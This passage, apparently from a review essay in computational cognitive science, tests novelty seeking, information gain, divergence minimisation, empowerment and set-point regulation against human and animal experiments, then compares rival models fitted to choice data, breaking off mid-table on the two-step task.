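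In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched for a goal picture by clicking on disks. There were ten other pictures, each with four disks. Seven formed a path to the goal and three were traps. In each path picture, one disk moved the person forward, two led to traps and one did nothing. The participants had seen all the pictures beforehand but didn't know how they were connected. Reaching the goal by clicking at random would have taken about 10,000 actions. The participants took 118 on average, although nothing told them when they were getting closer.

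Novelty can explain how they did it. Xu and colleagues estimate a picture's frequency as (visits to that picture + 1) / (total visits + 11). After 89 visits in total, a trap visited 29 times has a frequency of 0.30 and a novelty of 1.20, while a picture never visited has a frequency of 0.01 and a novelty of 4.61. People kept falling into the traps early, so the pictures near the goal became the most novel. Anyone who headed for novel pictures would therefore approach the goal without knowing where it was.

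The researchers compared 13 algorithms, including one that chose at random. The best one sought novelty and used surprise only to adjust how fast it learned. This adjustment helped explain how people adapted after the experimenters secretly swapped two pictures. During the first search, the algorithm predicted 51% of people's choices, compared with 46% for the best surprise-seeking algorithm, 36% for the best one that relied only on high initial estimates of the value of untried actions, and 25% for guessing. The gap between novelty and surprise is modest. Xu and colleagues call the surprise-seeking models "uncertainty-seeking", but none of the algorithms was rewarded for information gain, so the experiment did not test that alternative. Every action also had a fixed result, so nobody could get stuck watching noise.

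### People who keep returning to noise

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added the noise and the rival explanation that had been missing. Their environment had two traps, a path of six pictures leading to a goal, and 50 pictures that appeared at random. A disk on the path's fourth picture led to one of these 50. From there, one disk always led back to the path, while the other two led to another random picture. The experimenters made sure that every participant entered the random part at least once.

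Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a goal five times. In practice, each participant could reach only one of them, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The experimenters randomly assigned the value of each participant's reachable goal. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first round, the 4-franc group had no financial reason to explore, while the 2-franc group could reasonably hope to find a more valuable goal.

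The less the goal was worth, the longer people searched in later rounds and the more of that time they spent in the random part (both correlations were about −0.5). The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part after finding the best prize. Participants were not simply lost, because when the experimenters later asked them to draw a map, at least 75% correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

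Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models that differed only in what made exploring rewarding: novelty, information gain, surprise, or nothing beyond initial optimism about untried actions. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty seeking was the best model for most people, followed by information gain, and it came first within each of the three groups. It also reproduced 43 summary statistics of people's behaviour more accurately than the other models. When the researchers simulated 60 participants from a known model, their method always identified that model.

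The winning model is still a rough description. It predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first round, where guessing gives 33%, and over 60% in the last. It has 27 free parameters, and the researchers say they cannot be confident that it reflects how people think.

These results are a problem for active inference models in which information gain is the only reason to explore. Once such an agent has learned that the 50 pictures come at random, it has no reason to return to the random part. In simulations, agents that sought information gain optimally did lose interest in that part over time. The 2-franc group is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because its members knew that better goals existed and the random part was a natural place to look for them. After 100 random jumps, a person would still expect to have missed six or seven of the 50 pictures. This explanation doesn't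 apply to the 4-franc group, but that group was small, and its members gave up only time by exploring.

### Could an entropy term explain it?

Divergence minimisation handles the noise better than information gain does. Novelty, averaged over everything a person meets, is the entropy of their inputs, and higher input entropy lowers the divergence. Hafner and colleagues treat exploration based on how often inputs occur as one way to estimate the entropy term.

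Suppose someone's target is spread evenly over the 58 pictures that are not goals. The random part contains 50 of them, so matching the target exactly would mean spending 86% of the time there, however well the person already knew that part. Adding goals to the target would pull the person back towards the path, and more strongly if the goal was worth 4 francs than 2. A fixed target could therefore explain why people kept returning to the random part and why those with better goals returned less.

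However, nobody has shown that one target fits all three groups. Modirshanechi and colleagues let the weights on novelty and money differ between groups. A divergence minimiser has less freedom, because a gain of one nat of entropy always offsets a loss of one nat of expected log target probability. A proper test would estimate the target from one group and use it to predict how long the other two groups wander.

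It also matters whether the target covers single pictures or sequences of pictures. For sequences, the relevant entropy is the uncertainty about the next picture given all the previous ones. If the person's own actions are predictable, this equals the average surprise. The surprise-seeking model fitted people's behaviour worse than the novelty-seeking one. Hafner and colleagues think a model of sequences estimates the entropy more accurately, so the version they prefer may fit this experiment less well.

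### Directed exploration

Researchers have also studied exploration in *bandit tasks*, where people choose repeatedly between options, like slot machines, with unknown payoffs. In an ordinary bandit task, people soon settle on the options that pay well, so the options they know least about tend to be the ones that have paid badly. Someone who chooses an unfamiliar option might be looking for information or just making a mistake.

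In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) separated information from reward by controlling what people saw first. Participants had to play one machine three times and another once before choosing freely. They favoured the less familiar machine more when they had six free choices left than when they had one. This is *directed exploration*, choosing an option in order to learn from it. A reward maximiser that plans ahead would do the same, since knowledge is worth more when there are more chances to use it. The result shows that people seek information, but not that they value it for its own sake.

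Cogliati Dezza, Noel and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct motivations to seek out information in healthy individuals and problem gamblers*, used a similar design to separate novelty seeking from a more general desire for information. In the study, 22 non-gamblers and 40 problem gamblers played 162 short games with three decks of cards. In half of the games, they first had to draw four cards from one deck, two from another and none from the third. The researchers then counted a free choice of the untouched deck as novelty seeking and a choice of the deck sampled twice as general information seeking. Novelty was the main motive for the non-gamblers. Problem gamblers sought novelty less and general information more.

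This looks like more evidence against information gain, but a calculation suggests otherwise. Cards from the same deck varied with a standard deviation of eight points. If a player expects the decks' averages to vary with a standard deviation of 16 points, one more card from a deck that has already supplied n cards yields an information gain of

½ ln( (n + 1.25) / (n + 0.25) )

This comes to 0.80 nats for the untouched deck, 0.18 for the deck sampled twice and 0.11 for the one sampled four times. Someone interested only in information would also strongly favour the untouched deck. The experiment distinguishes a bonus for the first look from a steady interest in less familiar decks, but not novelty from information gain. Distinguishing those two requires something like the random pictures, which stay novel after there is nothing left to learn.

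### Information that cannot be used

Better evidence that people value information itself comes from experiments where having the information changes nothing. Holm and colleagues designed a game in which 43 people steered a spaceship away from asteroids. Each asteroid was visible for 0.4 seconds before the player had to go left or right. Players could then accept a time penalty to find out whether they had avoided it.

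All players asked to be told the result at least some of the time, and more often when the outcome was less certain. Someone who steers correctly 95% of the time on one type of asteroid gains about 0.20 nats of information from being told the result. At 75% correct the gain is 0.56 nats, and at 50% it is 0.69. The rate of requests rose roughly in line with this gain. Players stopped improving within the first few hundred trials, but their requests did not reliably decline over the 800 trials. Holm and colleagues conclude that people wanted to know what had just happened, whether or not it would help them steer.

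The result fits an information-gain account if the hidden fact is whether this particular asteroid hit the ship. If the hidden fact is how well the player steers, the account predicts that requests will fade as players learn their own ability, and they didn't. A theorist could have chosen either hidden fact before the experiment.

Monkeys also want information they cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards*, let monkeys choose between two targets. One target led to a symbol that showed whether a large or small drink of water was coming, and the other led to a symbol unrelated to the size of the drink. The choice did not affect how much water the monkeys received, yet they strongly preferred the informative target. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin reported in 2015 that monkeys would even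 give up some water to learn the outcome of a gamble early.

The 2009 experiment comes close to comparing a revealing screen with a random one, and its result counts against a simple preference for varied inputs. Suppose there are two symbols and two sizes of drink, and the monkey's preferred distribution gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. If the monkey chooses the informative symbols, only two combinations can occur and the divergence is 0.693 nats, whereas if it chooses the uninformative symbols, all four are equally likely and the divergence is zero. A monkey minimising divergence from this distribution should therefore choose the uninformative symbols, but the monkeys chose the informative ones.

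A target that links symbols to drinks, like the joint targets that Hafner and colleagues propose, could reverse the prediction. Assuming such a link might be reasonable if the monkeys had already learned that symbols usually predict water. But an even target over inputs, which explains why people return to random pictures, cannot also explain the monkeys' choice. A reward theorist could instead say that a monkey enjoys looking forward to a large drink once it knows one is coming. That explanation is less convincing for bad news, but Holm and colleagues cite evidence that people also prefer to know whether and when they will receive an electric shock, perhaps because knowing lets them relax between shocks.

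### Do people seek what they can learn?

Hafner and colleagues predict that agents meet inputs in proportion to how well they can learn them. The best-known evidence bearing on this prediction comes from infants. In *The goldilocks effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events on a screen and used a statistical model to calculate how predictable each event was. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. Later researchers reported similar preferences for intermediate predictability in young children and macaques.

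An infant that only minimised surprise would keep watching the most predictable sequences, so this pattern counts against that version of the theory. The pattern fits the idea that infants avoid what they cannot learn and get bored with what they already know. But infants do not necessarily learn most from moderately surprising events. For example, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time stays moderately unpredictable even to someone who knows its bias exactly and has nothing more to learn about it.

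Studies of adults can measure learning more directly. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, let 52 people choose which games to play for at least 20 minutes. In each game, players pressed a key as dots crossed the middle of the screen, and faster dots made the game harder. Payment did not depend on performance or on which games people chose. Players generally began with easy games and moved to harder ones. Early in the session, they were most likely to repeat games of intermediate difficulty, as the infant results suggest.

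But many people also tried games that they could not learn. The hardest games in the larger sets moved so fast that players caught only about 10% of the dots, but most people given those sets tried them. When players could also ask for a new sequence of dots at the same speed, they chose even faster games, particularly towards the end. Baranes and colleagues think that people wanted to find the limits of what was available as well as to improve. People have to try a game to discover that they cannot learn it, so a few attempts are compatible with Hafner and colleagues' prediction. If people kept playing such games after discovering this, their behaviour would be harder to reconcile with the prediction.

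*Learning progress* is the rate at which someone's performance or predictions are improving. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among activities, one of which had no rule to learn. The models that best explained people's choices included learning progress. People also used their success rates, mainly to avoid activities that were too easy. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) likewise found that expected learning progress and novelty both contributed to exploration.

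These findings support part of Hafner and colleagues' prediction, but learning progress and learnability lead to different behaviour once learning is over. Suppose a person can master one of two games in an hour and will never improve at the other. During that hour, a person following either principle prefers the first game. Afterwards, a person who follows learning progress loses interest in it, while a person who meets inputs in proportion to how well they understand them keeps playing. The tendency to move on from easy games seems to fit learning progress better. However, Hafner and colleagues describe where an agent eventually settles, and a laboratory session of an hour or so may be too short to show that.

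### Empowerment

An agent may also explore to gain control. *Empowerment* is the influence of an agent's actions on its future observations, and its usual measure is the most information that the actions could carry about what comes next:

max I(a; s′)

Here a is the action, s′ is what follows, and the maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If each of four buttons reliably shows a different picture, empowerment is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. If two buttons show one picture and two show another, it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If all four show random pictures from the same set, it is zero, however varied the pictures are. Hafner and colleagues distinguish having options from using them. In their framework, an agent seeks to use its influence if its target links actions to the inputs that follow.

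Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for an empowerment motive in 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects, which they can combine in turn. They found that players tried combinations they expected to succeed, but also favoured objects that would let them make many more. The second preference disappeared in a version without recognisable names or meanings, so players evidently relied on everyday knowledge to guess which objects would be useful.

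The sample is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, but a reward maximiser who plans ahead would also seek useful ingredients. The aim of the game is to discover objects, and a player who makes such an ingredient now will probably discover more later. To show that people value control itself, an experimenter would have to offer control where it brings no further discoveries or prizes.

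The random pictures in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment offered variety with little control. On most of the path, the three disks led to three different results, so one-step empowerment was ln 3, or 1.099 nats. At each random picture, one disk led back to the path and the other two both led to a random picture, so empowerment fell to ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An agent seeking only immediate control would have stayed on the path, but people kept returning to the random part.

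## Recorded movement and bodily regulation: do animals keep a spread or a set point?

The glass knifefish, a South American river fish, spends the day hidden among roots and other plants. When the current sways its shelter, the fish swims back and forth to stay inside. It can do this in complete darkness because it produces a weak electric field and senses how nearby objects distort the field. It also makes small movements that don't seem necessary for staying in the shelter, and these get larger when its electric sense works less well.

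Chen, Murphey and MacIver (2020), in *Tuning movement for sensing in an uncertain world*, propose that animals make such movements to gather information. On their theory, called energy-constrained proportional betting, an animal divides its time among places in proportion to the information it expects to gain in each, as far as its energy allows. The actual distribution is the share of time the animal spends in each place, and the target distribution is the expected information in each place, rescaled to add up to 1.

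### Betting on where the information is

An animal usually learns most about a shelter's position by sampling the shelter's signal where it changes most steeply, rather than where it is strongest. Suppose the signal falls off on both sides of the shelter like a bell curve. At the top of the curve, the signal hardly changes if the shelter moves slightly, so a reading there is a poor guide to its exact position. The curve is steepest one standard deviation from the centre. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the animal moves along a line of length 1 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.06, so an animal that is fairly sure where the shelter is has two informative places to visit, about 0.06 to either side of it.

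If the left of two places offers 60% of the expected information and the right offers 40%, an information maximiser goes left and stays there, while a proportional bettor splits its time 60/40. Maximising works well if the animal's beliefs are roughly correct. But noise can make an empty place look promising, and a maximiser can get stuck there, while a proportional bettor will also check elsewhere.

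The simulated animal starts with no idea where its goal is. It takes noisy readings and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For every position, it then calculates how much another reading there would be expected to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. It plans its next 2.5 seconds of movement to minimise

λ × (distance from ergodicity) + R × (effort)

and repeats the process when the plan runs out. A path is *ergodic* if the share of time it spends in each region equals that region's share of the expected information. The distance from ergodicity measures how far a path falls short of this, and λ and R set how much matching and effort count.

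The distance from ergodicity breaks the path and the target into waves of different lengths and adds up the squared differences between them, giving long waves more weight. Unlike KL divergence, it therefore depends on how far apart places are. Suppose information is spread evenly over ten stretches of river. One fish divides its time equally among five alternate stretches, and another among the five on the left. The KL divergence is 0.693 nats for both, but the distance from ergodicity is much smaller for the first fish because it is never far from the stretches it skips.

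Both measures are zero only for a perfect match, so the same behaviour would minimise both if time and energy were unlimited. When the animal has to compromise, the path that minimises one may not minimise the other. Evidence for proportional betting therefore supports matching in general more than KL divergence in particular.

### What four species did

Chen and colleagues filmed three knifefish in the dark while a motor moved a plastic shelter 17 mm either way, completing a cycle every ten seconds. In 11 of the 21 trials, they jammed the fish's electric sense with an interfering current. They measured *relative exploration*, the distance the fish swam divided by the distance the shelter moved. For the other species, they reused recordings from earlier studies.

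| Animal | Task | How experimenters weakened the signal | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass knifefish | Stay in a moving shelter | Electrical jamming | 21 |
| Eastern American mole | Find a source of odour | Blocking one nostril or crossing the airflow to the two | 17 |
| American cockroach | Find a source of odour | Trimming the antennae from about 4 cm to 1 or 2 cm | 51 |
| Hummingbird hawkmoth | Feed from a moving artificial flower | Dimming the light from 3,000 to 15 lux | 23 |

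Jammed fish explored more, and most of the extra movement was faster than the shelter's rhythm. Chen and colleagues estimate that it required about four times as much mechanical energy. Moles and cockroaches also wandered more from side to side when they could smell less, and moths in dim light made larger movements in response to the flower's medium-frequency swaying. Simulations of proportional betting changed in the same direction for all four species. When the signal is weak, the expected information spreads over more places, so an animal has to move more widely to match it.

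Chen and colleagues compared this with *infotaxis*, a rule under which the animal always moves to where it expects to learn most. With the moving shelter, infotaxis produced smooth tracking and a relative exploration close to 1, unlike the real animals. With a weak odour, it made the simulated mole and cockroach stop moving, because no direction was expected to yield much information, but the real animals did not stop.

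The extra movements also seem useful. Filtering them out of the simulated fish's path increased its error in locating the shelter from about 50% to about 75% of the distance the shelter moved to either side. It also increased the path's distance from ergodicity. But the filter reduced total movement, so this does not show that the fish benefited from dividing its time in the right proportions.

### How direct is the test?

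Schwartenbeck and colleagues estimated the students' snack preferences from the same choices they wanted to explain. Chen and colleagues instead calculated the target from how the sensory signal changes with position, how noisy it is, and what the animal could have learned so far. Their study is therefore close to a direct test of matching.

However, the target was not completely independent of the behaviour, because the researchers chose the width of the bell curve, the planning time and the weight on effort to fit the knifefish. They kept these values for the mole and cockroach, so those comparisons are a modest test of whether the fit carries over to other species, but they changed the planning time and the weight on effort for the moth. The general result does not depend on fine tuning, since a tenfold change in the weight on effort relative to matching only lowered relative exploration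 from 2.5 to 1.5. But nobody measured how informative each place was to a fish or a mole, and the simulations used the same idealised sensor for every species.

A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues calculated the distance from ergodicity only for simulated paths. For real animals, they compared the amount and speed of movement. These measures can't establish ergodicity, because a fish could double its movement without dividing its time in proportion to any distribution.

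The comparison with infotaxis also does not isolate the effect of the simulated animals' different objectives, because the animals differed in how far ahead they planned. The infotaxis animal considered only its next step (left, right or staying put), while the proportional bettor planned 2.5 seconds ahead. An animal becomes less certain about one side while it takes readings on the other, so an information maximiser that planned further ahead might also go back and forth.

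The evidence from other animals that Chen and colleagues discuss is mixed. Fruit bats point their sonar clicks to either side of an object instead of straight at it, which Yovel and colleagues interpreted as maximising information. Rats following an odour trail spent only about 12% of their path tracking its edge, where an information maximiser should go. In a study of human eye movements, about 70% of the places people looked were efficient choices for gathering information. The researchers attributed the other 30% partly to perceptual and motor noise, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people were betting on less likely places. The recordings of all four species involved a single goal and no distractors, so they cannot show whether animals divide their time among several promising places.

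### Movement without an information goal

Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control*, explain the same movements without a target distribution. Many biological sensors *adapt*, which means that they respond to changes and gradually stop responding to anything constant. In a simple model of the knifefish, the output of such a sensor is

output = (how steeply the signal changes with position) × (the fish's velocity)

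When the fish keeps still, this sensor's output is zero wherever the fish is, so the fish cannot tell whether it is in the right place. No controller relying on this sensor can hold the fish at rest at a chosen point. The fish has to keep moving, even if its only goal is to stay as close as possible to one position.

Lamperski and colleagues also report that animals from amoebae to humans make these movements in bouts, alternating between fast exploration and slower corrections. Knifefish switch more often in the dark and spend more time in the fast mode. In one of their models, a fish starts moving fast when its uncertainty about its position passes a threshold, and slows down once the uncertainty falls far enough. With suitable thresholds, this strategy tracked the shelter more accurately and with less effort than exploring all the time.

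Lamperski and colleagues reanalysed Chen and colleagues' recordings and found that jamming increased fast movement, as their control account also predicts. Proportional betting reproduces the increase without adapting sensors, and the control account reproduces it without rewarding information, so the increase is not evidence for one over the other. Lamperski and colleagues point out that both could be true of the same animal. But their model shows that a controller with a single preferred position can produce a wide spread of positions, so a recording of widely spread movement is not enough to show that the animal prefers to spread out.

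### How much variation should an animal want?

Bodily regulation raises the same question, because an animal might defend a single temperature or a range of temperatures. Suppose a lizard's body temperature varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of s degrees. Its target is a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The divergence is then

KL = (s² − 1)/2 − ln s

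| Actual standard deviation | Average squared distance from the mean | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.918 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.807 |

A set-point controller that minimises squared distance does best with the smallest possible spread, whereas a divergence minimiser does best with a spread of 1 degree. The minimiser's divergence grows without limit as its temperature becomes perfectly steady. Reversing the order of the two distributions swaps the figures for spreads of 0.5 and 2 degrees, but the best spread is still 1 degree.

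Most experiments on regulation cannot distinguish these two lizards. If the average temperature is wrong by d degrees, the divergence rises by d²/2 whatever the spread, so the divergence minimiser corrects the error, as the set-point controller does. Both also reduce a spread wider than 1 degree. They differ only when something has narrowed the spread below 1 degree, such as being kept in a chamber with a very steady temperature. If the lizard then had a warm spot and a cool spot, the divergence minimiser would move between them until its temperature varied as much as before, whereas the set-point controller would stay wherever its temperature was right.

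The knifefish experiment doesn't provide this test because jamming made the fish less certain, which widened the target itself. The experimenters didn't hold the fish's movements below their usual range and then let it move freely again.

### Reward as a return to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine set-point control with reinforcement learning. They define an animal's *drive* as the distance of its bodily state from a set point, which can cover several needs at once. The reward from any outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

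reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point is 38 °C and the drive is the squared distance from it. An animal at 36 °C has a drive of 4. Warming it by one degree lowers the drive to 1, for a reward of 3. The next degree brings a reward of 1, and a third degree, which overshoots the set point, brings a reward of −1. Warming is therefore more rewarding to a colder animal, and punishing past the set point. The animal learns by trial and error which actions bring these rewards.

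Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is the same as minimising deviations from the set point over time, provided that the animal discounts later rewards. For example, an animal with a drive of 4 could follow a plan that takes the drive to 1 and then to 0, or one that takes it up to 9 and then to 0. Without discounting, both plans earn a total reward of 4, because the second plan's loss of 5 is followed by a gain of 9. If a reward one step later is worth 10% less, the first plan earns 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the second earns −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, so the animal does better by avoiding the dangerous rise in drive.

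The animal evidence comes from older experiments that Keramati and Gutkin simulated. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, always after the same cue. The ethanol lowered the rats' body temperature on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without ethanol and the rats' temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain this, because a warming response at the cue reduces the total deviation over the day. A divergence minimiser that could learn would also warm itself in advance, since the ethanol shifted the average temperature. A simple thermostat would not, because it reacts only after the temperature has changed.

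In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water were given a yellow key instead. In one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals quickly switched to it, then pecked less as their thirst faded. In the other group, the key delivered the same amount of water directly into the stomach, and the animals never adopted it, even though water ended thirst equally well by either route.

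Any theory based only on the body's actual water level would wrongly predict that both groups would learn to use the yellow key. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by supposing that animals estimate from taste and other sensations in the mouth how much an outcome will help. Divergence minimisation would need a similar assumption, because water put directly into the stomach brings the body as close to its target as water the animal drinks.

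### Surprise without a preferred spread

Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive is equivalent to surprise in the free energy principle. They assume evolution has given a species a distribution p over bodily states, with p proportional to exp(−drive). The drive then equals −ln p, apart from a constant. If the drive is half the squared distance from the set point, p is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, like the lizard's target.

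Despite this resemblance to divergence minimisation, the theory lacks its entropy term. An animal that minimises its average drive wants to stay exactly at the set point, however wide p is. The width affects how urgently the animal corrects a deviation compared with its other needs, but gives it no reason to let its state vary. So Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal prefers a compartment with a steady energy supply to one with a variable supply and the same average. A divergence minimiser would prefer the variable supply if its energy level would otherwise vary less than its target distribution does.

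Other models share this feature. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory and likewise treats choice and learning as minimising surprise. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of animals in which each one expects a certain average distance to its neighbours and moves closer or further away to maintain it. The groups stay together and travel in one direction or circle, much like real schools of fish. But the expected distance works as a set point, so this resemblance is not evidence that fish prefer a varied distribution of distances.

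### Nutrients

Feeding studies also mostly measure averages. The locusts' and the baboon's nutrient ratios fit a set point, but an animal can reach the same average with very different amounts of variation. Suppose its target averages 25% protein, and it has one food with 10% protein and another with 40%. It could eat equal amounts of both every day and get 25% each time, or alternate between them from day to day and get the same average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

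A set-point controller prefers the first diet. Neither diet would suit a divergence minimiser whose target had a standard deviation of 5 points. It would eat half of each food on average, but let the share of the richer food vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The prediction also depends on the period the target covers, so a researcher would have to specify that period in advance. For example, if someone eats only bread at lunch and only fish at dinner, their diet varies from meal to meal but is the same every day.

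The baboon's daily energy intake varied a lot, but Johnson and colleagues only observed her, so the variation could have come from what she happened to find in the forest. The studies of rats given ethanol, animals pecking for water, and locusts mixing foods don't settle the question either, because none of them reduced an animal's usual variability and then tested whether the animal would restore it.

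Set-point theories can also be adjusted after the fact. Keramati and Gutkin explain why animals overeat very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the food's reward. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion supplies K units of nutrient, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With a bonus of 4 and portions of 1 unit, the animal eats as if its set point were 2 units higher. A theorist could fit almost any level of overeating by choosing either the bonus or a target distribution after seeing how much the animal ate.

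Regulation may also be looser than a set point suggests. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* defines homeostasis as keeping key internal states within a narrow range. An animal might do nothing while inside the range and act only when it reaches the edge. Its state would then drift within the range, producing a steady spread that the animal doesn't prefer to any other. If an experimenter narrowed this spread and then removed the restriction, the spread would return without any effort by the animal. Behaviour would support divergence minimisation over set-point control only if the animal gave up food or spent energy to become more variable.

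## Fitting rival models to the same choices

Most of the evidence so far compares a theory's general prediction with what animals or people did on average. Researchers can make a stricter comparison by turning each theory into a model that assigns a probability to every possible choice on every trial. They then check which model gave the highest probabilities to the choices the person made.

### How researchers score a model

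The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to a person's whole series of choices. This number is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the log probabilities of the individual choices. Suppose someone chooses 200 times between two slot machines. A model that gives each actual choice a probability of 0.6 has a log-likelihood of 200 × ln 0.6 = −102. Random guessing has a log-likelihood of 200 × ln 0.5 = −139.

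Most models have free parameters, such as a learning rate, which researchers tune to each person's choices. A model with more parameters can fit more closely even if it is only fitting noise, so the usual scores include a penalty:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the likelihood. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model with three parameters has a log-likelihood of −102 and a model with five has −98. Their AIC scores are 210 and 206, so the larger model does better. With 200 choices, BIC adds 5.3 per parameter, which gives scores of 219.9 and 222.5, so the smaller model does better. Researchers can also fit the parameters to some of the choices and test the model on the rest.

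These scores all compare only the models that researchers included, so one model will come first even if none of them resembles what the person was doing.

### Model recovery

A comparison may also be unable to tell its models apart. Researchers test for this with *model recovery*, in which they simulate choices from a known model, run the whole fitting procedure on them, and see whether it picks that model. Poschl (2025) reports this check for three active inference models in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*.

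The simulated agents could pull a left or right lever, ask for a hint about which lever was better (correct 85% of the time), or do nothing. In stable periods, the better lever paid off 90% of the time and the other 10%. In volatile periods, these rates were 70% and 30%, and the better lever switched every ten trials. One model had a fixed precision, which controls how consistently an agent picks the best-scoring action. In another, precision fell when the agent was unsure which lever was better. The "profile" model had two sets of parameters, one with a strong preference for hints, and mixed them according to the agent's estimate of how volatile the situation was.

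Poschl also simulated two simple reinforcement learners. One uses the epsilon-greedy rule, taking the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise picking at random. The other uses the softmax rule. The table gives average AIC scores for predicting 80 choices held out from fitting.

| Source of the choices | Fixed precision | Adjusted precision | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
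| Fixed precision | 9.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 |
| Adjusted precision | 10.1 | 17.4 | 51.7 |
| Profiles | 180.7 | 161.7 | 72.8 |
| Epsilon-greedy learner | 224.9 | 224.5 | 234.3 |
| Softmax learner | 223.0 | 224.0 | 241.4 |

The procedure correctly identified the fixed-precision and profile models, but it attributed the adjusted-precision model's choices to the fixed-precision model. The adjusted-precision model scored 7.3 points worse, mostly because it predicted the held-out choices less well than the simpler model, even though it had generated them. Poschl explains that the extra parameter did not improve the predictions enough to justify its penalty, but that penalty accounts for only 2 of the points. The search may be part of the reason, since it tried precisions of up to 16 for the simpler model but started from values no higher than 8 for the other.

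The profile model's settings were harder to recover than the model itself. Poschl simulated it with precisions of 2 and 4, but in the run reported in detail, the fits gave 5 for both, the highest value the search allowed. Poschl takes this to show that agents adapt through their liking for hints and not through precision. But the simulated agents did differ in precision, and the fits missed it. The fits were bound to show a difference in liking for hints, because the search kept the two values for that liking at a fixed ratio of six to one.

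A model can come first and still score worse than random guessing, as the last two rows of the table show. Guessing among the four actions gives a log-likelihood of 80 × ln(1/4) = −110.9 and, with no parameters, an AIC of 221.8. All three active inference models had a worse AIC than that on both reinforcement learners, yet one of them came first each time. The softmax learner probably chose almost at random, so perhaps no model could have predicted it. But the epsilon-greedy learner was highly predictable, and a two-parameter model that used its rule and was given its estimates would have an AIC of about 60.

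Poschl reasonably concludes that these active inference models are not flexible enough to imitate just anything. But the candidates included no reinforcement learning model, so the test doesn't show whether comparing active inference with reinforcement learning would identify the right model. Modirshanechi and colleagues' study of novelty seeking included this kind of check for all its rival models.

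### The two-step task

In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) fitted rival models to choices that other researchers had collected. In the *two-step task*, a person first picks one of two options. One option leads to a pink room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. Each room offers two more options, each with some chance of a reward. These chances drift over time, so the person has to keep learning.

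The task shows whether people plan. Suppose someone picks the option that usually leads to the pink room, lands in the blue room by chance, and wins. A *model-free* learner repeats choices that were followed by reward, so it picks the same option again. A *model-based* learner knows how the rooms are connected and switches to the other option, which is more likely to lead back to the blue room.

The reinforcement learning model in the comparison is a standard hybrid. It scores each first-stage option with a weighted average of a model-free and a model-based value, then chooses by the softmax rule with an added tendency to repeat the previous first-stage choice. It explores only through the randomness of its choices.

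The active inference model keeps a probability distribution over each option's chance of paying off, whereas the hybrid keeps a single estimate. It scores second-stage options by the form of expected free energy that counts information but not noise. A parameter λ sets the strength of the preference for wins, with a win e^(2λ) times as probable as a loss under the target distribution. λ therefore also sets how much information counts relative to reward. Suppose a person has tried one option 18 times and won nine times, and has never tried another. If they began with no idea of the odds, one more try yields 0.02 nats of information about the familiar option and 0.19 nats about the new one. This difference is worth about eight percentage points in the chance of winning when λ = 1, but less than one point when λ = 10.

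The only KL divergence in this score compares beliefs before and after an observation. If this model fit the choices best, that would be evidence that people prefer to gain information, but it would not show that they match a distribution of wins and losses.

Gijsen and colleagues tried four versions of the active inference model, with different rules for forgetting old evidence, and compared them as a group with the hybrid model. The table shows the estimated share of people whose choices active inference described better.

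| Data set | People | Outcome | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | Money | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | Money | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | Money | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | Avoiding electric shocks | 0.41 and 0.50 | 0.65 and 0.66 |

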